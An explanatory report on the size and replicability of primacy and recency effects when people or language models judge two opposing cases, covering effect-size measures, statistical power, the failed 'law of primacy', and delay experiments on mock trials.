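# How large and how replicable are order effects when people judge two opposing cases?

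## What is an order effect between two opposing cases, and how is its size measured?

An order effect is a difference in judgment caused only by which side, or which piece of evidence, a person encountered first. It is called a primacy effect if it favours the side heard first and a recency effect if it favours the side heard last. Either can arise when two parties argue in turn before someone who chooses between them, as in trials, election debates and AI debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a model picks the winner. In this report, "judge" means whoever decides between the sides, whether a juror, a reader or a language model, and "professional judge" means a person who judges in court for a living.

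Smith, in the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, traces modern persuasion research on order effects to Carl Hovland's group at Yale after the Second World War. Some experiments from that period produced primacy effects, others recency effects, and others neither. Because the results varied this much, researchers have to measure the sign and size of the effect rather than just ask whether order matters.

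In an invented dispute, a tenant wants a deposit back and the landlord says the flat was left dirty. The tenant's case (A) and the landlord's case (B) each fill one page. An experimenter randomly assigns 100 people to read A then B and another 100 to read B then A. Of those who read the tenant's case first, 40 side with the tenant, compared with 60 of those who read it last. Everyone read the same two pages, so only the order or chance differences between the groups can explain the gap, which favours the case read last.

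Counterbalancing means showing the same material in both orders to different people. Without it, the effect of order can't be separated from the effect of content. If all 200 people had read the tenant's case first and 60% had chosen the landlord, the landlord might have gained from going last or might have had the better case. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used 68 AI debates about four detective stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each story. That suited a test of rhetorical tricks, but any gap between first and second speakers could also come from the suspects each side had to accuse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instead presented every debate twice, once with the argument for the correct statement first and once with it second.

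### What researchers reorder

Experiments on order effects differ in what they reorder. Some swap two whole cases. Miller and Campbell, in a study described in LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, edited the transcript of a damages suit over a defective vaporizer so that all the plaintiff's material formed one long block and all the defendant's formed another. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave participants four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, and swapped the two sets without changing the order within each.

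Other experiments rearrange the items within a case. Pennington and Hastie (1992, discussed by Qiao and Lagnado) compared evidence presented as a story with the same evidence sorted by legal issue, and the arrangement changed jurors' decisions. Others move a single strong item. Costabile and Klein (also discussed by Qiao and Lagnado) presented the same incriminating evidence through either the first or the last witness, and participants convicted more often when it came last.

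To measure what a side gains by speaking first or last, researchers must swap the order of the whole cases. Both sides can save their best evidence for the end of their own case, so a large effect from one late witness does not mean that the side speaking last has an equally large advantage.

Experiments also differ in whether participants give one judgment after all the evidence (an end-of-sequence response) or a judgment after each piece (a step-by-step response). This distinction is central to Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model, in which each new piece of evidence changes the current belief by an amount that depends on that belief. Many of these experiments are mock jury studies, in which participants decide an invented or re-enacted legal case.

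"Primacy" and "recency" also name the tendency to recall the first and last items of a list, which the reference entry *serial position effect* distinguishes from order effects in general. Recall and persuasion need not go together, since Smith reports that memory by itself did not strongly predict who persuaded whom.

### When order ought to matter

For a judge who reasons by Bayes' rule, the order of a fixed body of evidence makes no difference to the final belief. The rule multiplies the odds of a claim by the strength of each new item, and multiplication gives the same product in any order. Suppose a reader starts at even odds on the tenant's claim. The tenant's page makes the claim three times as likely relative to its opposite, and the landlord's page halves the odds. Tenant first, the belief runs from 50% to 75% to 60%. Landlord first, it runs from 50% to 33% to 60%. (If the two pages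 overlap, the second adds less than it would alone, but the total is still the same both ways.)

People will not meet that standard exactly, and the blog post *Evidence Order Bias* proposes the looser standard that rational beliefs should not, on average, depend on evidence order in substantial and predictable ways. This looser standard is also appropriate for experiments, because they compare averages.

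An average order effect can hide large differences between individuals. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) had participants guess a hidden state from four signals that arrived one at a time. Three signals pointed one way and one pointed the other, and Sarnoff varied when the conflicting signal arrived. The order affected only a quarter to a third of participants, but their stated beliefs were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last. So an average order effect of 10 points may mean that everyone shifts slightly towards the latest speaker, or that a third of people shift by 30 points and the rest do not shift at all.

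When the second speaker has heard the first, the reply can expose a gap in the opening argument, so changing the order can also change the evidence the judge hears. Under the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, *Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* (2015), the US government argues first, the defence second and the government again in rebuttal. According to the committee notes, the defendant should know the arguments the prosecution actually made before deciding whether and what to reply. Judge Wilkinson (2020), writing for a federal appeals court, found error where a trial court let the government skip its first closing argument and keep its rebuttal, because this deprived the defendant of an argument to answer.

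Order can also matter to a rational listener for a subtler reason. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) models a question with five equally weighted aspects, each of which favours one of two debaters. The right answer is the side favoured by at least three. Debaters cannot lie, but the listener has time for only two arguments in total. Across the 32 possible states of the world, the best rule for a single speaker leads to four wrong decisions, and the best rule for simultaneous speeches leads to five. If one debater speaks and the other replies, the best rule leads to only three. Under every rule that achieves this, there is some pair of arguments for which whichever is made first wins if the other is given in reply.

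Listeners draw conclusions from what a reply leaves out. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a dispute over which of two television channels is better, with one expert report for each weekday. The opponent cites Tuesday's report. Wednesday's and Thursday's reports both favour the student's side, but the student has time to cite only one. About 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday's report was the stronger reply, presumably because skipping to Thursday's would suggest that Wednesday's favoured the opponent.

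In experiments, researchers usually write both texts in advance, so the second does not really rebut the first. A participant who does not know this may take the lack of a reply as a concession, and would then have a sensible reason to rate the second side lower. In live debates, the last speaker can reply to the other side, so the advantage of speaking last includes any support those replies earned on their merits.

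### Putting the size on a common scale

The basic measure is the order difference, which is support for a side when it goes last minus support for the same side when it goes first. A positive number means recency and a negative number means primacy. The tenant won 60% of readers when last and 40% when first, so the order difference is +20 percentage points. The result is the same if one counts support for the landlord, who also won 60% when last and 40% when first.

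Some studies instead report how often the last speaker wins, which is easy to confuse with the order difference. In a counterbalanced study with two possible verdicts, the last speaker's win rate exceeds 50% by exactly half the order difference. Here the last speaker wins 60% of the time, which is 10 points above 50%, so the order difference is 20 points.

Percentage-point differences are easy to read but hard to compare when support is near 0% or 100%, where it has little room to move. Odds ratios avoid this problem. If a side gets 40% support in one order and 60% in the other, its odds are 0.67 (40 to 60) and 1.5 (60 to 40), and dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 2.25. The same odds ratio would raise a side with 90% support only to about 95%. The order effect is equally strong in both cases on the odds scale, but in percentage points the second shift is about a quarter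 the size of the first.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They turn ratios into sums, so equal effects in opposite directions differ only in sign. The tenant's log-odds are +0.41 when the tenant's case comes last and −0.41 when it comes first. The difference is 0.81, which is the natural logarithm of 2.25.

Many experiments collect ratings (how likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the defendant is guilty?) where others collect verdicts. For ratings the usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. An approximate conversion links the two kinds of study:

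d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

This conversion assumes that each yes-or-no verdict reflects an underlying degree of support, which varies between people along a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, with a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. Multiplying the shift by √3/π (about 0.55) expresses it in standard deviations. For the tenant, 0.81 × 0.55 gives d = 0.45.

The conversion helps prevent the common mistake of reading a shift in ratings as an equal shift in verdicts. Suppose order moves average guilt ratings by 10 points on the 100-point scale and ratings have a standard deviation of 25. Then d is 0.4, which corresponds to a gap of about 18 percentage points in verdicts when opinion is evenly divided.

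### What a study of a given size can detect

Random groups differ by luck, so researchers conventionally call a difference significant when luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Power is the chance that a study reaches significance when a real effect of a stated size exists, and 80% is the usual target. For two proportions p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the number of people needed in each group:

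n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Near an even split this comes to about 3.9 divided by the square of the order difference, with the difference written as a fraction.

| Support when last v first | Order difference | Odds ratio | Difference in log-odds | Cohen's d | People needed per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% v 40% | +20 points | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.45 | about 95 |
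| 55% v 45% | +10 points | 1.49 | 0.40 | 0.22 | about 390 |
| 52.5% v 47.5% | +5 points | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.11 | about 1,570 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Most laboratory groups are much smaller than the lower rows require. Qiao and Lagnado's first experiment had 78 people in its end-of-sequence condition, or about 39 per order if the split was even. With groups of that size, a comparison of verdicts reliably detects only gaps of about 31 points or more, so a non-significant result is compatible with either no order effect or one of 15 points. Comparing ratings can reliably detect somewhat smaller effects, because a rating carries more information than a yes or no.

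Small samples also make significant results likely to overstate the true effect. Suppose the true order difference is 10 points and a researcher tests 50 people per order. The observed gap must be about 20 points to count as significant, which will happen roughly one time in six, and the published figure will then be at least about double the true difference. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls this by its established name, the winner's curse, and warns against inferring that an effect must be strong because it showed up in a weak study. In a worked example from *Dyslexia treatment studies*, with 20 people per group and 28% power, significant results overstate the true effect by a factor of 1.83 on average.

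The pattern also appears when researchers repeat published work with larger samples. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate positive findings from 164 papers, and 49% met the usual test of a significant result in the original direction. The median effect, as a correlation coefficient, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. For two equal groups, this means d fell from about 0.5 to 0.2, or from about 23 points to 9 on the verdict scale. Some shrinkage was bound to happen because the team chose only positive results to repeat. The same selection applies to any order effect that became famous because it was significant.

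### Repeating a study and testing the idea again

A direct replication follows the original protocol as closely as possible, for example by giving the tenant's and landlord's pages to 800 new people. *Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology* defines a conceptual replication as a test of the same hypothesis by a different method. A new experiment with a murder trial on video and a rating scale would be an example. *The role of replication studies in ecology* treats the two as ends of a continuum. This seems right, because even an exact reprint of a 1950s text about a controversy of that time cannot have the same meaning for readers today.

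If a large direct replication finds no effect, the original result was probably a fluke or an overestimate. The original may still be sound when a conceptual replication finds no effect, because the effect may depend on the topic, the delay or the way people gave their answers. Defenders of a classic finding can nearly always point to some such difference, so conceptual replications alone can't easily settle whether the finding is real.

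Direct replication can repeat a design flaw along with the result. *Explicating Exact versus Conceptual Replication* describes an effect from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, that many laboratories reproduced over decades. The effect turned out to be misleading because every repetition had the same design flaw. A fixed speaking order is a flaw of this kind. If the tenant always speaks first, ten exact repetitions of an experiment could find the same gap without showing whether it came from the order or from the landlord's better case.

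## Did the "law of primacy" in persuasion survive replication?

Some experiments find a primacy effect, but it did not hold up as a general law. In 1925, the psychologist Frederick Lund gave people opposing documents on controversial questions and found that the arguments they read first influenced their final position more than those they read later. He took this to be a general law of persuasion. Lawson (1968), in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, gives the law's usual wording: the side of a controversial issue that comes first changes opinion more than the side that comes last, "all other factors being equal".

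The law of primacy implies that the order difference should be negative for any topic and any audience, as long as the two cases are equally good. One sound, counterbalanced experiment that found recency would refute the law, though primacy could still be more common than recency.

Primacy also appeared outside persuasion. In 1946 Solomon Asch found that people formed a better impression of someone described as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious than of someone described by the same words in reverse order. This result probably made Lund's law look more secure than it was. Asch changed the order of traits describing one person, and listeners may well treat a list of traits differently from two opposing arguments.

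### The first repetitions

Harvey Cromwell reported a contrary result in *The relative effect on audience attitude of the first versus the second argumentative speech* (1950), based on a 1949 doctoral dissertation at Purdue University. When audiences heard argumentative speeches, the later speech had the larger effect on their attitudes. This was a conceptual replication, since Cromwell used speeches where Lund had used documents. If primacy holds for reading and recency for listening, as a defender of the law could argue, then primacy is not a law of persuasion in general.

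Carl Hovland and Wallace Mandell reported a more direct replication of Lund's experiment in the 1957 Yale volume *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. They found no consistent advantage for the side that came first. The two experiments were three decades apart, so the conditions could not match exactly. This does little to defend the law, though, because a general law should hold for new topics and new students.

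The other experiments in the Yale volume did not support the law of primacy either. They produced a mixture of primacy, recency and null results, as Smith describes in *Primacy/Recency Effects*.

Chance alone would produce some of this mixture of results. Suppose speaking last always gains a side 5 percentage points, and each experimenter tests 50 people per order. About three experiments in ten will then show a gap in the wrong direction, towards primacy, because of random assignment. With a true effect of 10 points, about one in six will. Small studies that point in different directions are therefore weak evidence that the effect itself changes direction. *Statistically significant* results in both directions are harder to attribute to chance. With a true recency effect of 5 points, fewer than one such experiment in a hundred would produce significant primacy. If several do, then either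 the effect depends on circumstances, or researchers ran many more experiments than they published, or some designs had flaws.

Hovland and his colleagues thought primacy depended on circumstances. They singled out commitment, because in many of these experiments people might do something that committed them to a view after hearing only one side. Someone who has declared support for the first speaker has a reason to stick with that speaker. Another circumstance was delay, which Miller and Campbell studied in 1959.

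### A search for conditions

By the early 1960s, researchers were testing factors that might influence order effects. Robert Lana tested familiarity with the topic in 1961, and Lana and Ralph Rosnow tested participants' awareness in 1963. Lana reviewed three theoretical interpretations of order effects in 1964, and Rosnow's 1966 review was titled "Whatever Happened to the 'Law of Primacy'?" By then, neither Lana nor Rosnow expected to find one rule for all cases.

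Rosnow, Holz and Levin (1966), in *Differential Effects of Complementary and Competing Variables in Primacy-Recency*, observed that earlier attempts to fit several variables into a single theory had not fully succeeded. They proposed instead that researchers could rank variables by how strongly they push towards primacy or recency. When a strong variable and a weak one conflict, the strong one should decide the direction. To find the ranking, they combined variables known to push in the same direction and variables known to push in opposite directions, and observed which prevailed. Strength of argument ranked near the top, while familiarity with the topic and delayed reinforcement (a reward that arrives some time after the message) ranked near the bottom.

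Argument strength doesn't fit well on that list, because an audience that prefers a strong opening speaker to a weak second one may be responding to content rather than order. So even if argument strength matters more than familiarity or reinforcement, we may learn little from that about the size of order effects. The finding does suggest that content will usually outweigh the other factors on the list.

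Lawyers were slower to give up on primacy. Lawson accepted in 1968 that newer experiments had shown it to occur "only under certain conditions". Yet Lawson also asked in the same article why the first of two equal communications is more persuasive "under most conditions", a much stronger claim than a record of primacy, recency and null results can support. According to *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022), a Dr. Dror cited the article in a lecture more than fifty years later as showing that order matters even in the courtroom. Lawson was particularly concerned about criminal trials, where the prosecution gives the first opening statement and the last closing argument. The prosecution therefore stands to gain from either primacy or recency, so this concern does not depend on the law of primacy being true.

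### Does the direction depend on how hard people think?

Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener made the most developed later proposal in a 1994 article subtitled "An Attitude Strength Perspective". In their account, the direction of the order effect depends on how much the audience thinks about the messages. People who think carefully about the first message form a firm opinion that resists the second, so they should show primacy. People who pay little attention form a weak opinion that the second message can easily replace, so they should show recency.

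In two experiments, Haugtvedt and Wegener varied how much the issue mattered to participants personally. Those with more at stake leaned towards the message they received first, and those with less at stake towards the one they received last. Smith describes this account slightly more broadly, saying that primacy requires people to be both motivated and able to process the messages, so tiredness or distraction should also favour the last speaker.

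This would explain much of the earlier confusion. If half of an audience is attentive and shows an order difference of −10 points, while the other half is inattentive and shows +10, the average is zero. Two experimenters who recruited slightly different students, or chose slightly duller topics, could get opposite results.

But on an older view, thinking makes the order effect smaller rather than turning recency into primacy. Krugman (1965), writing about advertising, quoted Hovland's 1957 conclusion that order matters more for people with "relatively weak desires for understanding" than for people with high "cognitive needs". Krugman compared this with memory experiments on nonsense syllables, where people best remember the first and last items in a series, and suggested that unimportant messages work on people in much the same way as meaningless ones. According to Smith's account of Philip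 Tetlock's work on impressions of other people, both primacy and recency also tend to fade when people feel responsible for a decision or think the outcome important.

An experiment that finds less recency among attentive listeners fits both views. If inattentive listeners show an order difference of +15 points (recency), Hovland would expect attentive listeners to show a difference near zero, and Haugtvedt and Wegener would expect a negative one (primacy), say −10. To tell the views apart, an experiment has to find clear primacy among attentive listeners, as Haugtvedt and Wegener reported. Even showing that attention changes the order difference by 20 points, from +10 to −10, takes nearly 200 people in each of four groups, or almost 800 in all, if the experimenter collects yes-or-no verdicts. Collecting ratings instead would reduce that number, but not to the size of a typical laboratory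 study.

In 2001, Richard Petty and colleagues compared people who were more and less motivated to think, and varied whether the arguments came in two separate blocks, one per side, or ran together without a clear break. With separate blocks, the more motivated people leaned further towards primacy than the less motivated, as Haugtvedt and Wegener would predict. Without a clear break, the pattern reversed. One possible explanation is that a careful listener can settle on an opinion only if one case is complete before the other begins. If so, the claim that careful judges favour the first speaker holds for two long speeches but may fail for a rapid exchange. Kassin and colleagues had already studied the same difference in motivation among mock jurors in 1990.

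The amount-of-thinking account is a plausible hypothesis with some direct support, and it is much better than the law of primacy, which it replaced. But within a few years of its first test, researchers added a second condition to it. That could be progress, or they could be explaining each new inconsistency with another variable. Large experiments in which the direction of the order effect is predicted in advance would help to decide which.

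### When one communicator presents both sides

Liekefett and Becker (2026) did make a prediction in advance, in a set of experiments on a related problem reported in *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*. They recruited people in Germany who believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. Participants read about individual studies that seemed to support homeopathy and about the scientific consensus that it is no more effective than a placebo, with some reading the studies first and others the consensus first. They had to pass a short comprehension check on each text before going on. They then chose one of three statements: that homeopathy works, that it does not, or that they had no idea.

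Between the two texts, participants also rated how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy. In the third experiment, the researchers dropped this rating for some groups. The table shows the order difference for the consensus, which is the share of participants who ended up rejecting homeopathy when the consensus came last minus the share who did when it came first.

| Experiment | Participants, all groups | Rating between the texts | Order difference |
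|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 286 | yes | +16 points |
| 2 | 322 | yes | +15 points |
| 3 | 516 | yes | +18 points |
| 3 | (same experiment) | no | −3 points |

The recency effect is large and unusually steady with the rating and disappears without it. The researchers preregistered this comparison in the third experiment, recording the prediction and the analysis before collecting the data. In that experiment, the order differences with and without the rating are about 20 points apart, with a standard error of 8, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 36 points. In an exploratory analysis on the log-odds scale, which compared only those who rejected homeopathy with those who still believed in it, the rating changed the order effect by 1.14, or a Cohen's d of about 0.6.

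The −3 is also uncertain. With roughly 100 people per group, the margin of error is about ±11 points, assuming that the two halves of the experiment were equally precise. The result rules out a recency effect as large as the one with the rating, but not 5 points of recency or 10 points of primacy. This also makes it a weak test of the amount-of-thinking account. Under that account, we would expect primacy here, because people who believe in homeopathy and have to pass a comprehension check are presumably paying some attention. The data are consistent with either a small primacy effect or no effect.

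Liekefett and Becker argue that a rating matters so much because it commits people to what they have just said. People who read the supportive studies first tend to rate homeopathy research as trustworthy, which makes it awkward to dismiss that research when they then learn that the same field rejects homeopathy. People who read the consensus first can call the research untrustworthy and keep their belief. The ratings fit the first part of this explanation. After one text, trust ratings were about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations higher among people who had read the supportive studies than among those who had read the consensus. After both texts, the two orders differed by barely more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Among people who read the supportive studies first, those who gave up their belief tended to keep their trust in the research, and those who kept their belief tended to lower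 it.

This pattern fits the consistency explanation, but it would also appear if some people found the consensus convincing for other reasons and kept trusting the research that had convinced them. The belief-adjustment model offers another explanation. It predicts recency when people respond in steps, and dropping the rating removed a step as well as a commitment.

This can be compared with what the Yale group suspected about commitment. The order effect depends as much on what people commit to as on when they commit. Someone who commits to the opening speaker's conclusion should resist the second speaker, which produces primacy, while someone who commits to a source's trustworthiness should find it harder to resist whatever that source reports next, which produces recency.

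For the same reason, the result does not transfer directly to two opponents. In these experiments both texts reported on one body of research, so trust in the supportive studies could extend to the consensus. A listener who trusts the first of two opposing speakers has no such reason to believe the second, and may have reason to doubt them. The texts also differed by design. One described isolated studies and the other described the evidence as a whole, so the consensus explained how supportive studies could exist even if homeopathy does not work. Opponents in a debate do not usually put each other's evidence in context this way.

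A single communicator, unlike one of two opponents, can also leave the other side out. Much of the older research on "two-sided" messages concerns this choice, not speaking order. According to a summary in *The Communication*, Hovland, Janis and Kelley concluded that presenting both sides works better in the long run if the audience disagrees at the outset or will hear opposing propaganda later, and works less well if the audience already agrees and will hear nothing more. In the third homeopathy experiment, the group that read only the consensus changed its mind most often. A search for "two-sided persuasion" will find research on both this choice and speaking order, which are separate questions.

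Even for single communicators, the best order is unsettled. Wang and Huang (2024) studied messages about in-person teaching during the pandemic and found that a challenge to people's views worked better after a message that affirmed them. Xu and Petty (2024) found that acknowledging the reader's side worked better at the end. Liekefett and Becker point out that Xu and Petty measured openness to the opposing view, not change of belief. They also note that when the acknowledgement came first, Xu and Petty's message began by announcing that an argument for face masks would follow, so readers already knew what the message would argue.

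### What a typical message effect looks like

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed pooled data on 30 choices a persuader can make, such as using humour, telling a story, stating a conclusion outright and making a threat sound more or less severe. The data came from 1,149 studies with about 280,000 participants. Speaking order is not among the 30 choices, so the review gives no estimate of the order effect, but it does give a sense of what size would be normal. It would help to have a pooled estimate for the order of opposing messages to compare with these results.

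The effects are usually small. The median of the 30 average effects was a correlation of about 0.10 (a Cohen's d of 0.2), or about 9 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided, and the largest was 0.29. Using strong rather than weak arguments had an average correlation of 0.19, or about 17 points. If a typical order effect were 15 or 20 points, speaking position would matter about as much as the quality of the arguments. This is possible, but showing it would take better evidence than a few small experiments.

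To measure consistency, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study should fall 95 times in 100. A confidence interval is narrower because it concerns only the average effect across studies. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values. The median limits were correlations of −0.16 and 0.37, or about −15 and +35 points. Presenting both sides instead of one had an average effect of almost exactly zero across 107 studies, but in a single new study it could plausibly help or hurt by about 25 points.

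The history of the law of primacy looks fairly ordinary. Lund found an effect in one direction and Cromwell found one in the other, and the effects of most other choices about how to word or arrange a message also vary in direction. Researchers usually hope that specifying the right conditions will make the results consistent, as the amount-of-thinking account tries to do. O'Keefe and Hoeken tested this on 93 sets of studies that shared one specified condition, such as a type of audience or message. In 90 of them, the prediction interval still included both positive and negative effects. With two specified conditions, this was true of 211 sets out of 214. Even using the condition that gave the most consistent results for each choice narrowed the median interval only from 0.52 to 0.40. None of those conditions concerned speaking order, whose effects may turn out to be more consistent. But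 knowing that a judge is attentive and that the two cases come in separate blocks is still not enough to be confident about which side the order will favour.

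## Does a delay turn a recency effect into a primacy effect?

A delay can weaken a recency effect, but the main experiments do not show it turning recency into primacy. The idea that a delay could do this comes from Norman Miller and Donald Campbell's *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion* (1959), the study that used the vaporizer trial. Miller and Campbell varied the gap between the two cases and the delay between the second case and the judgment. Each was either close to zero or a week, which made four schedules.

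### A model based on forgetting

People forget new material quickly at first and then more slowly. Miller and Campbell supposed that each case loses its persuasive force in the same way, starting when the listener hears it. On this account, the side with more force left at the time of judgment has the advantage.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each case has a strength of 100 when it ends. The first case falls to 90 while the listener hears the second, to 50 after a week and to 45 after two weeks. The second case falls to 40 after a week. The order effect is the second case's strength minus the first's, so a positive number means recency.

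| Schedule | First case | Second case | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, no delay | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| No gap, week's delay | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Week's gap, no delay | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| Week's gap, week's delay | 45 | 40 | −5 |

Four schedules make six pairs, and the model predicts which schedule in the pair should show more recency for five of them:

- With no delay, a gap increases recency (+50 against +10), because the first case has had a week to fade.
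- With a week's delay, a gap still increases recency, but only slightly (−5 against −10), because the first case is by then on the flat part of its curve.
- With no gap, a delay reduces recency (from +10 to −10), because the second case still has most of its steep fall ahead of it.
- With a week's gap, a delay reduces recency much more (from +50 to −5), because the second case falls steeply while the first hardly changes.
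- A gap without a delay produces more recency than a delay without a gap (+50 against −10).

The remaining pair compares both waits with neither. Here the answer depends on the exact shape of the curves.

Forgetting alone cannot produce primacy. If both cases were forgotten at the same rate over time, the older one could never be the stronger, and a long delay would only reduce the order effect to about zero. The negative numbers in the table appear only if the first case leaves a more lasting impression than the second (50 against 40 after a week). That assumption is a mild form of Lund's law of primacy. The prediction that a delay produces primacy depends on it, but the five comparisons do not.

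### Three tests of the model

Chester Insko tested the model again in *Primacy versus Recency in Persuasion* (1964). Wilson and Miller followed with *Repetition, Order of Presentation, and Timing of Arguments and Measures* (1968), which lists the opinion results of all three studies side by side. Positive numbers again mean recency.

| Study | No gap, no delay | No gap, week's delay | Week's gap, no delay | Week's gap, week's delay |
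|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Campbell | 0.06 | −2.11 | 1.67 | −0.11 |
| Insko | −0.60 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Wilson and Miller | 17 | 0 | 16 | 2 |

The studies use different units, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. For example, Wilson and Miller's 17 is not necessarily ten times as large an effect as Miller and Campbell's 1.67.

Miller and Campbell's results agree with all five predictions. The other two sets agree with four each, though in both sets one of the four is nearly a tie (0.43 against 0.39, and 2 against 0). Agreement with four is weak evidence on its own, because four numbers in random order would satisfy at least four of the predictions a quarter of the time. But three sets would agree this well by chance only about once in 200 tries, so some part of the model is probably right.

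We can find out which part by averaging over the schedules. In Miller and Campbell's data, a delay lowered the score by about 2.0 and a gap raised it by about 1.8, as the model predicts. In Insko's, a gap raised the score by about 1.0, but a delay made no difference on average, because it lowered the score when there had been a gap and raised it when there had not. In Wilson and Miller's, a delay lowered the average score from 16.5 to 1, while a gap changed it by only half a point. So of the two later studies, Insko's supported only the model's prediction about gaps, and Wilson and Miller's supported only its prediction about delays.

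Wilson and Miller's experiment is the easiest to put on a common scale. They gave 320 students seven-minute excerpts from the vaporizer trial. Their opinion tables imply a difference of about 4.25 points between the two orders among students who judged at once. The error variance was 16, so the standard deviation was 4 and Cohen's d was about 1.06. After a week, d was between 0 and 0.1. (These values are calculated from Wilson and Miller's tables, not reported by them.) On the verdict scale, a d of 1.06 corresponds to an order difference of about 45 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided, and a d of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of less than 5 points.

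An effect of 45 points is very large for research on persuasion. Even the largest average effect in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review was a d of about 0.6. Single studies often differ greatly from the average, and this one used a single trial, so there is little reason to expect the same figure from other material. There is stronger evidence for the drop over a week. If the students were evenly divided among the schedules and orders, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.7 to 1.35 without a delay, and from about −0.25 to 0.35 with one. The delayed result therefore rules out a recency effect close to the original size, but it is compatible with a primacy effect of up to about 12 points.

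Because the excerpts were short, students who heard the cases back to back and judged at once had heard the first case only about seven minutes earlier. Under the forgetting model, they should have forgotten very little of it and shown less recency than students who had heard it a week before, but they showed just as much. Most of the fading may happen within minutes, or the latest case may have a temporary advantage that has little to do with forgetting the earlier one. Either would explain why the week's gap did not increase recency. With only two delays to compare, zero and a week, it's also impossible to tell whether the last speaker's advantage lasts for an hour or for several days.

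Another experiment tested whether the order effect could be shifted without a week's wait. 160 undergraduates read excerpts from a jury trial, with either the prosecution or the defence first. They showed significant recency in both their opinions and what they retained. Inserting material from a different trial, either between the two sides or just before the opinion rating, did not change the order effect. The extra material may have been too short to cause much forgetting. But if a few minutes of further reading could remove the last speaker's advantage, the insertion before the rating should have reduced it.

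Primacy after a delay also did not appear when the topic was closer to students' lives. In a master's thesis, *Attitude Change in Relation to the Primacy-Recency Problem and Retention-Acceptance Factors*, Johnson (1970) gave students written statements for and against their university's pass-fail grading system. They filled in an attitude scale beforehand and again either straight after reading or a week later. Johnson expected recency in the immediate group and primacy in the delayed one, and found neither. This was a conceptual replication, so it doesn't show that Miller and Campbell's primacy result was a fluke. Students may already have had views on grading that the statements could not change much, whereas few people have a view about the defective vaporizer in Miller and Campbell's case.

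None of the three rows in the table shows a switch from recency to primacy. Miller and Campbell found primacy after a delay, but students who judged the same back-to-back cases immediately had shown no order effect. Miller and Campbell did find recency when the cases were a week apart, and a delay before judgment reduced it to about zero. Wilson and Miller's much larger recency effects also fell to about zero after a delay. We would expect this if both cases fade along the same curve, and it doesn't support the extra assumption that the first case lasts longer. That assumption depends on a single number, Miller and Campbell's −2.11.

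### How much does memory explain?

Remembering more of one side's case is only weakly correlated with favouring that side, although the two should go together if people judge from what they still remember. In Wilson and Miller's data, opinion and retention correlated at 0.28, so differences in retention account for about 8% of the variation in opinion. Johnson found a correlation of 0.09, or less than 1% of the variation. Johnson reports that Miller and Campbell also measured retention and concluded that it did not account for the change in attitudes.

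Miller and Campbell suspected, as Hovland had in 1957, that acceptance mattered more than memory. A listener can remember an argument and still think it is a bad one. Johnson's measure of acceptance did correlate more strongly with final attitudes than memory did, at 0.46, or about 21% of the variation. But this doesn't explain much, because someone who accepts the arguments against pass-fail grading probably already opposes it, and the correlation doesn't show why order would affect which arguments people accept.

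Group averages can make memory look more important than it is. LibreTexts reports that when a week separated Miller and Campbell's two cases, people remembered much more about the side they heard last and also judged it more favorably. The textbook suggests that memory explains the recency effect, but the delay could have affected memory and opinion separately. If memory caused the recency effect, the people with the most lopsided memories should also have had the most lopsided opinions, and the low correlations suggest that this was true only to a small degree. In 1977, William Crano's *Primacy versus Recency in Retention of Information and Opinion Change* still treated memory and opinion as separate outcomes.

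A weak correlation makes sense if people form their opinions while they listen. Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment Depends on Whether the Judgment Task*, distinguished two kinds of task. In an online task, people update their opinion as information arrives, and can later report it even if they have forgotten the reasons for it. In a memory-based task, they form no opinion until someone asks for one, and must then build it from what they can recall. Memory and judgment should therefore correlate in a memory-based task, but need not in an online one.

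People who know they are hearing a trial and will have to decide it are probably judging online, even if the experimenter asks for only one judgment at the end. But a purely online account does not easily explain why the recency effect disappeared in Wilson and Miller's delayed groups. If students had settled on an opinion as the second case ended, they should have reported much the same opinion a week later. Perhaps people keep a running opinion but partly rebuild it when asked after a long delay, in which case neither account is complete.

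The correlations may also be too low because most researchers measured memory by asking participants to recall the original information. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, compared such recall tests with "self-generated" measures, which are intended to capture what is in a person's mind at the time of judgment. Only the self-generated measure showed a relationship between memory and judgment. In experiments on late incriminating evidence, Costabile and Klein also found a larger role for memory than the 1960s studies did.

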